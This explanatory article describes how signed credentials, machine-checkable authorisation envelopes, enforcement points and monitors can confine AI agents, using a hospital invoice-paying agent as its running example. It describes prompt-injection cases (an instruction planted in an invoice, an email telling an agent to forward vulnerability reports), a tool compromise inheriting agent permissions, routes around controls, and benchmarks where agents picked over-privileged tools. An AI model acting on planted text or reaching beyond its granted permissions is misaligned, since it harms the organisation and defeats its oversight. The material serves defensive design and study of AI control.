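# Binding AI Agents to Authorised Limits with Cryptographic Credentials, and Raising Alerts When They Step Outside

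## The parts of the scheme and who is asking for it

An AI agent is software in which an AI model chooses and carries out actions through tools, with little human approval of individual steps. An organisation that lets an agent act on its systems can write down what the agent may do, sign that statement with a cryptographic key, and tie it to keys that belong only to the agent. A separate component compares every request with the statement and blocks whatever falls outside it, while a monitor alerts staff when the agent attempts something unauthorised. Most of these tools predate AI agents, and banks, cloud providers and web services have used signed credentials for decades to control what people and ordinary programs can do. It is still unclear how well the tools suit software whose next step nobody can fully predict.

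### An agent that pays a hospital's suppliers

A language model on its own only produces text. To turn it into an agent, developers wrap it in an ordinary program, called the harness, and give the model descriptions of tools, such as a function that looks up an invoice or one that schedules a payment. When the model outputs a tool call, the harness runs it and adds the result to the model's next input. This repeats until the task is complete. The harness makes the network connections and handles any keys, so the model never needs to see a key. But invoices, emails and web pages enter the same stream of text as the instructions, so someone can steer the model by planting a sentence in an invoice. In this attack, called prompt injection, the agent follows text in the data it reads as if it were an instruction from its principal, the person or organisation that the agent acts for and that answers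 for it.

Take a hospital group that uses an agent to process invoices from its suppliers. The group is the principal, and it sets these limits:

| Action | Resource | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Read | Invoices and supplier records | 08:00 to 18:00 |
| Schedule a payment | Suppliers already on file | Up to $5,000 each and $40,000 a day, 08:00 to 18:00 |
| Any | Patient records and payroll | Never |

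The agent's envelope is such a statement in a form that a machine can check. It specifies which actions the agent may take, on which resources, under which conditions and until when. The agent's domain is the set of systems and data that the envelope covers, which here is accounts payable.

The group runs 50 agents, each making 20,000 requests a day. Together they make a million requests a day, or about 28 a second if spread evenly over the ten hours. Eight payments of the largest size exhaust an agent's daily payment limit. Because that limit applies to each agent separately, the 50 agents together could schedule $2 million a day without breaking any limit. An agent that could add a supplier could pay anyone, so restricting payments to suppliers "already on file" protects the hospital only because the agent can read supplier records but cannot change them.

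An attempt by the agent to open a patient's record counts as out-of-domain access even if it fails. A $4,900 payment against a forged invoice in a genuine supplier's name passes every check because the envelope permits it, yet the money goes to the wrong recipient. Such misuse inside the envelope is much harder to catch.

### Hashes, keys, signatures and tokens

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length. SHA-256, a common choice, produces 256 bits. The same file always gives the same hash, changing one comma gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to make two files that share a hash. A hash can therefore stand in for a document or a program. If the hospital computes the hash of the invoice agent's code on Monday and gets the same result on Friday, the code on the disk is the same on both days.

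A digital signature needs two keys, which are large, mathematically related numbers. The owner keeps the private key secret and shares the public key freely. The signer's software computes the signature from the private key and the message (usually from its hash). Anyone with the public key can check the signature but cannot use that key to create one. A valid signature proves that someone with the private key signed exactly these bytes, but not that the statement is true or wise. If a finance director types $50,000 instead of $5,000 and signs, the $50,000 limit is valid. A thief who copies the private key can produce signatures as valid as the owner's.

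A credential is signed data that an agent presents to show who it is or what it may do, and the issuer is the party whose signature makes it valid. Programs usually send credentials as tokens, which are short pieces of data included with a request. Many services accept bearer tokens, which anyone who has them can use. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes technical standards and guidelines for government and industry, discussed what this means for agents in August 2026. According to NIST's *Back to the Future*, bearer tokens and fixed API keys (secret strings that open a service to any program that has them) do not prove identity, and people often leave them unprotected in configuration files and logs. An agent that carries such a secret from tool to tool has many chances to leak it.

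Proof of possession largely prevents the use of stolen credentials. The credential contains the agent's public key, and the sender has to sign with the matching private key to show that the issuer gave it the credential. A thief who copies only the credential cannot use it.

### Who sent the request, and whether it may go ahead

Authentication establishes who sent a request, and authorisation decides whether that request may go ahead. If the invoice agent asks for a patient's record, the system should refuse even if the agent's signature is valid. Designers often confuse the two because a human user who logs in successfully also gets a standing set of rights.

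Services decide whether to allow a request in one of two basic ways. The first is an access list, which is kept with the resource and names who may do what to it. The service authenticates the caller and looks up the name. Removing a name is easy, but finding everything one agent can reach means reading every list. The second is a capability, a token that itself carries the right to perform stated actions, so the service checks the token without looking up the holder. The holder can also pass on a weaker version, such as one that only permits reading invoices. This is called attenuation if the recipient cannot undo the reduction. Capabilities are harder to cancel once they are in circulation. A scheme for agents will normally need elements of both, with a register of which agents exist and a token that states what each may do.

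A program can also get its rights from the identity it runs under, whatever the request is for. This is called ambient authority. A program that runs under a clerk's account can open everything the clerk can open. That is tolerable for a spreadsheet, whose code does the same thing each time. But an agent chooses its next action partly from text it has just read, so any instruction that reaches the model, whatever its source, could lead the agent to use any of the clerk's rights. Security engineers use the term "confused deputy" for a program that an outsider tricks into using its own rights.

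The practice is nonetheless common. NIST describes people who give agents their own passwords, and local installations in which the agent runs with all of its user's rights, so no one can tell from the records what the person did and what the software did. If the hospital's clerk also covers payroll two days a month, an agent using that clerk's login can reach payroll every day. Rudolf Rojas, who leads security for an IT programme at the US Department of Agriculture, objected to the practice in October, in remarks quoted in MeriTalk's *Agencies Urge AI Agent Access Limits, Weigh Human Oversight* (2026), saying, "I would not want to give an agent my privileges or roles."

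### One request from start to finish

The hospital's finance department decides the limits, and its security team writes them in a form that software can check. At 07:30 the issuer, a service that guards a signing key, prepares a credential for one of the 50 agents. It may first require attestation, which is signed evidence of what software a machine is running, usually produced by the machine's hardware. It then signs the credential, which contains the envelope, the agent's public key and an expiry time of 18:00 the same day.

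At 10:14 the agent reads an invoice for $3,200 from a firm that supplies surgical gloves. The model outputs a call to the payment tool. The harness attaches the credential, signs the request with the agent's private key and sends it. Before reaching the payment system, the request must pass an enforcement point, a component that can block it. If the payment system also accepts requests by another route, the rest of the scheme provides no protection.

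The enforcement point first checks the credential. The issuer's signature must be valid, and the credential must not have expired or been revoked, meaning withdrawn early by the issuer. The signature on the request must match the public key in the credential. The enforcement point then compares the request with the envelope: scheduling a payment is a permitted action, the glove firm is on file, $3,200 is below $5,000, and 10:14 falls between 08:00 and 18:00. To check the daily limit, it also needs the sum this agent has already scheduled today. A credential issued at 07:30 cannot contain that sum, so someone has to keep a running total. If the total is $30,000, the payment goes through and the total rises to $33,200. At 16:40, with the total at $38,000, a second invoice for the same amount would bring it to $41,200, so the enforcement point refuses it.

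Both decisions go into a log that the agent cannot write to. A monitor reads the log for requests that deserve attention. A refusal at the daily limit late in the afternoon probably just means the day was busy. But processing invoices never requires a patient's record, so the monitor raises an alert if the agent requests one, even though the enforcement point has already blocked the request. The alert goes to a responder, either a person on duty or an automatic rule backed by a person. The responder can suspend the agent, have the issuer revoke its credential, and use the log to work out whether the cause was a bug, a planted instruction or a stolen key.

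### What official bodies recommend

The Australian Signals Directorate, with its counterparts in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, made the fullest official request for such a scheme in May 2026, in *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*. The agencies want each agent to have its own cryptographically anchored identity, with unique keys or certificates. They want operators to keep a trusted registry of agents, periodically compare it with the agents actually running, and deny access to any agent or key missing from it. A central service should verify identity and authorisation for every request, and agents should supply fresh cryptographic proof before each privileged call. The agencies also recommend attestation, signed commands, short-lived credentials and logs kept out of the agent's reach.

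One of the scenarios that the agencies invented to explain the risks closely resembles the hospital case. A company gives a procurement agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews its permissions only at deployment. An attacker compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow, inherits the agent's permissions, changes contracts and approves payments. No alert goes off, and the audit log looks legitimate because a trusted agent made every request. In another scenario, the system is vulnerable because it keeps reusing a decision it made at start-up, which is an argument for checking each request afresh.

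The same agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and to require human approval before any high-impact action. It is debatable whether a $5,000 payment to a known supplier is low-risk, and $2 million a day across 50 agents looks riskier. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners leave it to the system's designers and operators to decide when approval is required, and say that the agent itself must not decide this.

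People cannot approve every request at this scale. A clerk who spent ten seconds on each of one agent's 20,000 daily requests would need more than 55 hours a day. NIST also warns of consent fatigue, in which people who see too many prompts start to click "allow" without reading. Officials disagree about how much human oversight to require. MeriTalk reports that at the event where Rojas spoke, an adviser at US Customs and Border Protection insisted on a human in the loop at all times, while Rojas doubted that agencies had the staff for it.

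NIST's own work is at an earlier stage. In February, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) published a draft, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, that outlines a possible demonstration project and includes about two pages of questions for reviewers. They asked what counts as strong authentication for an agent, how an agent might prove its authority for a specific action, and how to grant the least privilege necessary when nobody can fully predict what the agent will need to do. They proposed to build on existing identity standards and limited the first phase to agents inside an enterprise, where the owner controls both the agent and the systems it uses. The hospital's agents fit that description. The project leaves agents from untrusted outside parties for later. The draft drew over 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent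 Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026).

*Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*, by Booth and three co-authors (2026), followed on 27 October with ten tenets. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* (2026), they treat each agent as an accountable identity, separate from the people and systems it works for and traceable to whoever launched it. Access should be minimal, temporary and revocable, and people should be brought in as the stakes rise. What an agent may do should stay separate from what it decides to try, and its actions should leave a tamper-evident record that it cannot alter. These tenets come close to describing the scheme above. Biometric Update adds that NIST concedes current standards and technology do not fully meet every tenet. A practice guide with worked examples is due at the end of the project, and the project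 page of NIST's cybersecurity centre (NCCoE), *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still invites comments. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term that a September 2026 executive order requires federal agencies to use for AI.

In mid-October, NIST and two of the US agencies behind the May guidance published a further document, on incidents in which agents act without authorisation. It is mainly for organisations that train or test very capable agents. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an executive at the security company Mitiga objects that the recommended monitoring covers the model, harness, host and network but omits identities and tokens, through which a deployed agent acts. Mitiga has a commercial interest in the subject, but the omission matters to the hospital because it can watch its own credentials and payment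 system far more easily than it can a vendor's model.

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published a Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI in January 2026. It is broader and less technical than the May guidance. Its four parts cover assessing and bounding risks in advance, keeping people meaningfully accountable, technical controls, and the responsibilities of end users. The first part includes limits on the tools and data an agent can reach.

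None of these documents is legally binding on its own. The May guidance consists of recommendations, the February paper is a draft that sets no requirements, the tenets are a blog post, and Singapore's framework and NIST's practice guides are voluntary. A customer or insurer could write any of them into a contract, and the hospital would then have to comply. In the United States, older law already covers part of the problem. The security rule under the health privacy law HIPAA requires hospitals to restrict electronic patient records to people or software programs with access rights, and to record activity in the systems that hold them. That covers the invoice agent's exclusion from patient records, though hospitals can enforce it with ordinary account permissions and no signed envelope.

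## Writing the limits so that a machine can check them

A clerk told to "pay our suppliers' invoices on time" already knows that this does not cover opening patient files or paying the same invoice twice. An enforcement point can use only the request, its own records and the written rules. To turn the job description into an envelope, the hospital has to replace each expectation with a test on a recorded value, or find another safeguard where no such test can capture it.

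### From a job description to an envelope

The limits first list the actions the agent may take. "Handling invoices" could mean reading, paying or disputing them, or deleting duplicates, but the hospital wants the agent only to read and pay them. The limits then list the resources each action may use, which here are invoices, supplier records and the accounts of suppliers on file. Next, they restrict the arguments, which are the values the agent fills in when it calls a tool, such as the payee and the amount. Without these restrictions, an agent with permission to schedule payments could pay any sum to anyone.

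Other limits restrict when and how often the agent acts. A rate limit caps the number of requests in a period and mainly catches software stuck in a loop. Each invoice agent averages 2,000 requests an hour, so the hospital might set the cap at 4,000. A cumulative budget caps the total amount paid over a period. The hospital needs both, because the eight payments that exhaust an agent's daily budget are far too few to trigger a rate limit.

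The enforcement point should refuse any request that the envelope does not cover. If it allowed such requests by default, the hospital would have to foresee every harmful action, and the agent could immediately use any new function that the payment system's vendor added.

A rule can also hold a request until a person approves it. The hospital does this only when the bank details of a supplier on file have changed in the last 30 days, because fraudsters often redirect payments by persuading a company to update an account number. The hold is an extra check on requests within the hospital's limits and does not raise any of those limits.

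*Least privilege* is the principle that a program should have only the access its job requires. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) applies it to tools, arguments, the data a permitted call returns, and the authority an agent passes to a helper. It is easy to forget to limit the returned data. The invoice agent may need a supplier's name and status, but the full record could also contain a contact's private phone number. The service can remove that number before the model reads the record.

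### The invoice agent's envelope in full

*Agent Authorization Envelope (AAE)* (Kroehl, 2026) proposes a format for such limits and an exact procedure for checking them. It is an individual Internet-Draft, a working paper that anyone may submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), a major Internet standards body, and it has no standing as an IETF standard. Kroehl submitted the first version in May 2026 through the channel for independent submissions, and the IETF's record shows that the draft left that channel in July. The September revision expires in March 2027. The draft is useful here as a worked example because it is detailed enough to show choices that a looser description would hide.

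The hospital's limits for one working day look like this in the draft's format. Phrases in angle brackets stand for longer strings of characters. The example omits the surrounding credential, which names the agent and carries the issuer's signature.

```json
{
  "mandate": {
    "actions": ["read", "pay"],
    "purpose": "Process supplier invoices",
    "scope": "accounts-payable",
    "principal_did": "did:example:hospital-group",
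    "ratification_authorities": [
      { "did": "did:example:payables-supervisor",
        "public_key": "<supervisor's public key>",
        "role": "payment approver" }
    ],
    "grants": [
      { "action_binding": "sha256:<hash of: read, invoices>",
        "type_fields": ["verb", "resource"],
        "disposition": "allow", "constraints": [] },
      { "action_binding": "sha256:<hash of: read, supplier records>",
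        "type_fields": ["verb", "resource"],
        "disposition": "allow", "constraints": [] },
      { "action_binding": "sha256:<hash of: pay, supplier account>",
        "type_fields": ["verb", "resource"],
        "disposition": "allow",
        "constraints": [
          { "type": "exact", "field": "supplier_status",
            "value": "on_file" },
          { "type": "exact", "field": "currency", "value": "USD" },
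          { "type": "range", "field": "amount_cents",
            "lo": 1, "hi": 500000 } ] },
      { "action_binding": "sha256:<hash of: pay, supplier account>",
        "type_fields": ["verb", "resource"],
        "disposition": "hold",
        "constraints": [
          { "type": "exact", "field": "supplier_status",
            "value": "on_file_new_bank_details" },
          { "type": "exact", "field": "currency", "value": "USD" },
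          { "type": "range", "field": "amount_cents",
            "lo": 1, "hi": 500000 } ] },
      { "action_binding": "sha256:<hash of: read, patient records>",
        "type_fields": ["verb", "resource"],
        "disposition": "forbid", "constraints": [] },
      { "action_binding": "sha256:<hash of: read, payroll>",
        "type_fields": ["verb", "resource"],
        "disposition": "forbid", "constraints": [] },
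      { "action_binding": "sha256:<hash of: pay, payroll>",
        "type_fields": ["verb", "resource"],
        "disposition": "forbid", "constraints": [] }
    ]
  },
  "constraints": {
    "max_transaction_value":
      { "value": 5000, "currency": "USD", "required": true },
    "daily_payment_total":
      { "value": 40000, "currency": "USD", "required": true },
    "rate_limit":
      { "value": 4000, "window": "PT1H", "required": true }
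  },
  "validity": {
    "not_before": "2026-12-07T13:00:00Z",
    "not_after": "2026-12-07T23:00:00Z",
    "single_use": false
  }
}
```

In the mandate block, the "actions" list sets the outer limit on what the agent may do, and optional grants narrow it by attaching conditions to particular actions. Each grant identifies its action by a hash of the verb and the resource. The hash omits the amount and the payee because otherwise every payment would count as a different action and need its own grant.

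Default refusal already covers patient records and payroll. The three "forbid" grants protect against a later mistake, because a prohibition overrides any "allow" grant that someone adds for the same action. They cover only reading and paying, because a grant for an action missing from the "actions" list would make the whole mandate invalid. Editing and deleting are not on that list, so default refusal has to block them.

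The constraints block holds limits that may depend on stored information, such as a count of recent requests. Kroehl defines keys for the largest transaction and the rate, but not for a cumulative budget, so the hospital added "daily_payment_total" itself. The draft requires a service to reject an envelope if it does not recognise one of the constraints, unless the issuer has marked that constraint as optional. A payment system unfamiliar with the hospital's key would refuse every request, which is inconvenient but safer than ignoring the budget.

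The validity block sets the hours in universal time. The values above are 08:00 to 18:00 on the US east coast in winter, and the hospital would have to shift them by an hour in summer. The block can also contain a web address for checking whether the issuer has revoked the envelope. The hospital leaves this address out because the September revision advises services against making that lookup yet and has them reject any envelope that includes the address.

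Units can also cause mistakes. Ranges inside a grant accept only whole numbers, so the hospital writes payments there in cents, but the constraints block uses dollars for the same ceiling. An administrator who typed 5000 in both places would cap payments at $50.

### Three payments through the procedure

Suppose the agent asks to pay three suppliers. The glove firm from the earlier example is owed $3,200. A laundry firm that changed its bank details nine days ago is owed $1,850, and a scanner-repair firm is owed $6,200. For each request, the enforcement point works through seven steps:

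1. Compute the hash of the requested action, here "pay, supplier account".
2. Select the grants that describe an action by the same fields, a verb and a resource. All seven qualify.
3. Keep those whose hash matches. Two remain, the "allow" and the "hold" grant for supplier payments.
4. Refuse the request if none remain.
5. Refuse it if any remaining grant is a "forbid".
6. Test the remaining grants in the order in which they appear, and stop at the first one whose conditions all hold. The result is PERMIT for an "allow" grant and PENDING for a "hold" grant.
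7. Refuse the request if no grant passes.

The three payments differ only from the sixth step onwards:

| Payment | "Allow" grant | "Hold" grant | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3,200, gloves | All conditions hold | Not tested | PERMIT |
| $1,850, laundry | Status fails | All conditions hold | PENDING |
| $6,200, scanner repair | Amount fails | Status and amount fail | DENY |

An upper limit, such as the $5,000 ceiling, belongs in the range of an "allow" grant. The procedure's fifth step ignores the conditions attached to a "forbid" grant, so forbidding payments above $5,000 would block supplier payments of any amount.

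The laundry payment waits for the supervisor named in the mandate, who can sign an approval for that payment alone. Kroehl lets the same person override a refusal, including one caused by a "forbid" grant. The hospital's "never" for patient records therefore means "never without an approver's signature", unless the records system rejects such overrides.

The supplier's status must come from the payment system's records. If the agent provided it, a sentence planted in an invoice could cause the agent to enter "on_file" for a supplier whose details had just changed, and the check would pass based on false data.

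Kroehl wants any two checkers with the same envelope and the same request to reach the same decision, so that an auditor can reproduce it later. Grants therefore cannot use a clock, counter or stored total. The range limits each payment but not their sum, so a $5,000 payment that passes once will pass again a second later, and only the running daily total stops repeated payments.

### Rules written by hand and limits derived from the task

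A person wrote every limit in the hospital's envelope in advance. Organisations often write such limits in a general policy language, such as Cedar, which is designed for authorisation, or the language used by Open Policy Agent, a tool that keeps access rules separate from application code. A person can review these rules before they take effect, and the same request gets the same answer each time. Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *MiniScope*, acknowledge how much these languages can express, but object that correct policies take considerable expertise to write and often don't fit tasks that change as they unfold. The second objection matters little for an agent that only processes invoices, but more for a general assistant that might tidy a mailbox in the morning and write a report in the afternoon.

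Alternatively, a language model can write a new policy for each task. *Contextual Agent Security* (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025) describes Conseca, a Google prototype in which the model receives the user's request and only background information that the developer trusts. The model then lists the tool calls the task needs, with conditions on their arguments and a reason for each. When asked to answer urgent work emails for a user called Alice, it allowed emails from Alice to work addresses with "urgent" in the subject line and prohibited deletion. Ordinary code then enforces the policy, so a malicious email that the agent reads later cannot change it.

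Tsai and Bagdasarian had an agent attempt 20 office tasks on a simulated computer, five times each. It completed an average of 14.0 tasks without any policy, 12.0 with Conseca, 12.2 under a fixed policy that banned only deletion, and none under a fixed policy that banned every change. They also planted an email telling the agent to forward messages about security vulnerabilities. The deletion-only policy did not block the forwarding. Conseca blocked it except when the user had asked the agent to carry out the tasks in urgent emails. Both fixed policies were crude, so the comparison doesn't show how well a carefully written one would have done.

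Conseca depends on the model understanding what the user wants, and a policy written before the agent reads any untrusted data cannot anticipate what that data will require. For example, if the user asks the agent to "pay today's invoices", the right payees and amounts appear only in the invoices, which the policy-writing model must not see. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) adds that Conseca assumes the policy-writing model is safe, and that a hijacked agent could cause harm through a series of actions that each look innocent. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) describes a similar system for coding agents, which predicts a ceiling for the whole task before the agent has read any project files.

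MiniScope relies less on a model. The agent proposes a plan, and a conventional solver computes the smallest set of permissions that covers it. The user approves any new permissions, and the system then checks each call. The permissions are OAuth scopes, the bundles of functions that a service such as Gmail lets a user grant to another program. When Zhu and colleagues had models from 2025 choose the scopes instead, proprietary models found the smallest set in 70–83% of cases and open ones in 20–34%. The solver also showed that ChatGPT's Gmail connector had requested access to 50 functions when 32 were enough.

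Models have since become better at a similar but easier choice. In *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, Xu (2026) gave six frontier models ready-made lists of permission sets. In 99.0% of 1,708 decisions, they picked a set that could not be replaced by another sufficient set on the list that allowed only some of the same operations. But in 22.1% of decisions, another option was at least as good on all four of Xu's measures of risk.

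MiniScope can restrict an agent only as precisely as the scopes allow. It does not stop an attack that changes the arguments of a permitted call. A scope for scheduling payments would allow a $500,000 payment as well as a $500 one, so the hospital would still need its $5,000 limit.

The two approaches can work together. Noyan's *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* proposes a ceiling for each role, a narrower set of permissions for the task at hand, and a list of forbidden combinations. In the hospital, the finance department would write the ceiling by hand, and a model or solver could only reduce it. A mistake by the model or solver might block useful work or leave an unnecessary permission in place, but it could not raise the $5,000 limit.

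### Choosing a plan that fits, and keeping the limits intact

A solver that minimises permissions takes the agent's plan as given. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, a survey from November, argue that the choice of plan matters just as much. An agent preparing a report might process approved records locally, or it might fetch a larger dataset and send it to an outside analysis service. Every permission in the second plan may be essential to that plan, although the first plan does the job with less disclosure. Their condition is that, among the plans that achieve the goal well enough, the agent should choose a plan π for which

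A(π) ⊆ G

where A(π) is the set of permissions that the plan needs and G is the set that the agent currently holds. If the agent finds no such plan, it can ask for a specific extension, offer a reduced result or ask the user to clarify.

Agents do not reliably choose this way on their own. *ToolPrivBench*, a 2026 benchmark, tests whether an agent chooses a more powerful tool than the job needs, and *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) reports that 6 of 11 agents did so in more than 30% of cases across 544 scenarios. If an invoice is hard to read, the hospital's agent should request a clearer copy through staff before asking permission to upload the document to an outside service.

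Limits can also be lost between the approved policy and the systems that enforce it. In Zhou and Zhang's example, a user allows an agent to send one particular summary to Alice, and the policy records both the content and the recipient. But the system then issues a credential that gives a general permission to send mail, without either limit. The mail service checks the credential, which is valid, and delivers the summary to Bob, even though every component has followed its own rules.

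Zhou and Zhang state the corresponding condition as

α(E(M(P))) ⊆ ⟦P⟧

Here P is the approved policy, and M(P) is the set of credentials and rules that put it into practice. E(M(P)) is everything those controls actually allow, α translates it into the policy's own terms, and ⟦P⟧ is everything the policy allows. In words, the controls must not allow anything the policy does not. They may allow less, which blocks some useful work but breaks no limit.

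Software can check the condition only if the policy and each tool's effects are written in a suitably restricted language, the translation leaves out no possible effect, and no route bypasses the controls. The tool descriptions must also stay current, because a tool's effects can change while its name and arguments stay the same. For example, a mail tool might start copying messages to an outside archive.

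Kroehl's draft guards against one form of this loss by requiring any service that cannot evaluate the grants to reject the entire envelope. Otherwise, a payment system that looked only at the "actions" list would find "pay" and could approve $50,000. The hospital still has to make sure that the payment system does not also accept a general "schedule payments" permission from the same agent.

### What a monitor can enforce

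Some rules cannot be enforced by any enforcement point, however well they are written. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) establishes what a monitor can enforce if it watches a program step by step and can stop it before a forbidden step. Such a monitor has information only about what has happened so far, not about what the program will do later or would have done with different data.

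Schneider proved that such a monitor can enforce only *safety properties*, rules that some identifiable bad event would break. Each run of the program must be judgeable on its own, and a violation must show up after a finite number of steps and be impossible to undo later. Access control meets these conditions, since a forbidden request is a bad event. So do rules that depend on history, as Basin (2012) also notes. In Schneider's example, a program may not send messages after it has read a file. The monitor needs only two states, "no file read yet" and "file read", and it blocks sending once a file has been read. The hospital's daily total works the same way, with a sum in place of the two states. The grants in Kroehl's draft cannot express either rule because they have no memory.

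"The agent eventually pays every valid invoice" is not a safety property. The agent could always pay an outstanding invoice tomorrow, so the rule is never definitely broken. Adding "within 30 days" means the rule is broken if the deadline passes without payment, but a monitor that can only block actions cannot make the agent pay on time. The hospital needs a reminder or a member of staff for that.

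A monitor also cannot enforce rules about what information reveals, but for a different reason. A payment note discloses something about a patient if the note would have been different had the patient's record been different, and a single run is not enough to determine that. The monitor can only enforce a stricter rule that rules out the leak, such as the ban on opening patient records. Even that ban does not help if a supplier puts a patient's name on an invoice.

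Schneider's result also assumes that the monitor catches every relevant step. A program may have many ways to send a message, some of them obscure, and the rule against sending has to cover them all. An agent could send one through an email tool, a web request or a comment field in a shared document.

### Permitted payments that are still wrong

In June 2026, Kaul, Lan and Gupta (2026), in *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents*, argued that even perfectly enforced permissions leave a gap. Suppose an agent may issue refunds up to a certain amount and proposes one below it. The permission does not settle whether this refund needs a manager's approval or the customer's consent, or whether it falls in a period when the company has suspended refunds. Their framework, AgentBound, therefore adds two checks to the ordinary permission. One uses rules that the agent's owner has signed, and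 the other uses the service's description of what the action does and whether anyone can reverse it. Each check permits the action, sends it for review or denies it, and the strictest answer prevails. (An unrelated system, also called AgentBound, confines the programs that provide an agent's tools.)

The argument is right that permission does not make an action appropriate, but an ordinary envelope can cover several of its examples. A hold can require a manager's approval, and a validity period can exclude certain dates. If the hospital's stores department records deliveries, a further condition can require confirmation that the gloves arrived. Cases are harder when no system records the decisive fact or when the record is false. The forged $4,900 invoice from the earlier example would also pass the extra check if it matched a real delivery. Kaul and colleagues have designed a benchmark for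 their framework but have not yet published results from it.

### Testing whether the envelope fits

An envelope that refuses every request would block every attack, so counting blocked attacks is not enough to judge one. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* recommends also measuring wrongly refused requests and the burden on users, and notes that the field has no agreed criteria. The hospital can still run its own test in a copy of the payment system.

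To find out whether the envelope is too narrow, staff replay a month of requests that they have confirmed as legitimate, including a month-end, and count the refusals and holds. Every refusal is an error in the envelope or an exception that someone has to justify. The number of holds also needs a limit, because staff have to review each one. If each of the 50 agents schedules 20 payments a day and 5% of them wait for approval, staff face 50 decisions a day, which take more than four hours at five minutes each.

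Testing whether the limits are too wide starts with requests that should fail, including a payment of $5,000.01, one made a minute after closing time, one to a supplier not on file, a ninth payment of $5,000 on the same day, and an attempt to open a patient's record. Staff should send these requests through every route the payment system accepts, because a limit written correctly in the envelope can still be missing from the controls. Zhou and Zhang likewise recommend examining which unauthorised effects remain possible, as well as what the agent did.

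Staff then remove one permission or tighten one limit at a time and replay the legitimate month. If nothing fails, the envelope was probably wider than the work required. For example, if no agent had scheduled more than $25,000 in a day, the $40,000 budget would let a thief schedule $15,000 more than the work ever used. The hospital might keep some of that margin for a winter surge in orders, but it should choose the amount deliberately.

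This trimming does not always lead to a single best answer. Xu generated tasks from the permissions that Microsoft and Google publish for their services. There was no single smallest sufficient set for about 30–33% of the tasks on Microsoft Graph, which gives programs access to Microsoft's cloud services, and for 3.2% of those built from Google's resource groupings. For example, to read basic information about a project in BigQuery, Google's data-analysis service, a program can hold a permission that covers 286 functions in 10 services and includes writing data, or a read-only one that covers 565 functions in 27 services. An organisation that mainly fears tampering would choose the read-only permission, and one that mainly fears leaks might choose the narrower one. Xu proposes showing such alternatives to the person who approves the permissions.

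## Issuing credentials that carry the limits

Anyone who can edit an unsigned envelope can raise the $5,000 limit, and nothing ties the limits to a particular agent. The issuer solves both problems by signing the envelope together with the agent's public key.

### From registration to renewal

The hospital first registers each of its 50 agents separately, recording a name, a responsible member of staff, the software version and the envelope. Separate entries take more work than a single shared one, but they let staff tell which agent made a payment and suspend one agent without stopping the rest. *Agent Identity Framework* (Sharif, 2026), an Internet-Draft that expired in October, criticises OAuth for identifying the registered application but not the individual agents running inside it. OAuth is the most widely deployed standard for letting a program use a service on someone's behalf.

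The agent's machine then creates a key pair and sends the issuer the public key. It also signs a random number that the issuer has just chosen, to show that it holds the private key. If the issuer created the keys instead, a copy of the private key would exist outside the agent's machine, perhaps in a backup.

Any program running under the same account can read a private key stored in an ordinary file. Keeping the key in a separate signing process with its own account is safer. A security chip, such as a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), is safer still because it signs on request and never releases the key. Malicious code on the machine may still be able to get signatures from the chip, but it cannot copy the key and use it elsewhere.

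Before signing, the issuer must check that the machine requesting agent 17's credential runs agent 17. A member of staff can type in a one-time code at enrolment, although attestation gives stronger evidence. The issuer must then take the envelope from the register and never from the agent, because a hijacked agent could submit wider limits.

The issuer sends the credential to the harness over an encrypted connection. If a payment system accepts only a password or an API key, an intermediary can hold that secret for the agent. In SUDP, one of the systems Zhou and Zhang survey, a custodian holds the credentials, checks that the user approved a precisely described operation, and carries out only that operation.

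The hospital renews the credential every morning. The agent signs the renewal request with its existing key, and the issuer reads the register again, because copying the old credential with a later date would keep limits that the finance department had since reduced. The key also needs replacing from time to time, and the service accepts both the old and new keys for a short period so that requests in progress don't fail.

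### The invoice agent's token

The credential for 7 December could be a JSON Web Token (JWT), a common format for signed data. This is its content without the header and signature:

```json
{
  "iss": "https://issuer.hospital.example",
  "sub": "invoice-agent-17",
  "aud": "https://payables.hospital.example",
  "jti": "agent17-20261207-01",
  "iat": 1796646600,
  "nbf": 1796648400,
  "exp": 1796684400,
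  "cnf": { "jkt": "<hash of agent 17's public key>" },
  "authorization_details": [
    { "type": "agent-envelope",
      "envelope": "<mandate, constraints and validity blocks>" }
  ]
}
```

The first three fields identify the issuer, the agent and the service that should accept the token. The "jti" field is a serial number that staff can use to find the token in the log or revoke it. The three times are in seconds from the start of 1970. The issuer signed the token at 07:30, and it works from 08:00 to 18:00. The "cnf" field, short for "confirmation", ties the token to the agent's key.

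When a request arrives, the service makes these checks:

1. Check the token's signature with the issuer's public key, taken from the service's own settings. A key supplied with the token proves nothing, because a forger can supply one too.
2. Confirm that the issuer and the intended service are the right ones.
3. Compare the times with the service's own clock.
4. Look for the serial number among revoked tokens.
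5. Hash the public key that accompanies the request and compare the result with "cnf".
6. Check that the agent's signature on the request is valid, recent and not a repeat.
7. Compare the requested action with the envelope.

A service that skips the first check may carefully enforce limits that an attacker wrote.

### Choosing a format

Some credentials only identify the agent, while others also contain its limits. SPIFFE, a standard for identifying programs in data centres and clouds, is of the first kind. It gives each program a short-lived certificate or token with a name such as "payables/agent-17", and the service has to look up what that name may do. Uber, Stripe and Netflix use SPIFFE in production, according to *AIP* (Prakash, 2026).

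An OAuth token usually lists scopes, the broad permissions described earlier. An extension called Rich Authorization Requests replaces or supplements them with structured details, such as a payee and a maximum amount. The hospital's token uses the extension's "authorization_details" field.

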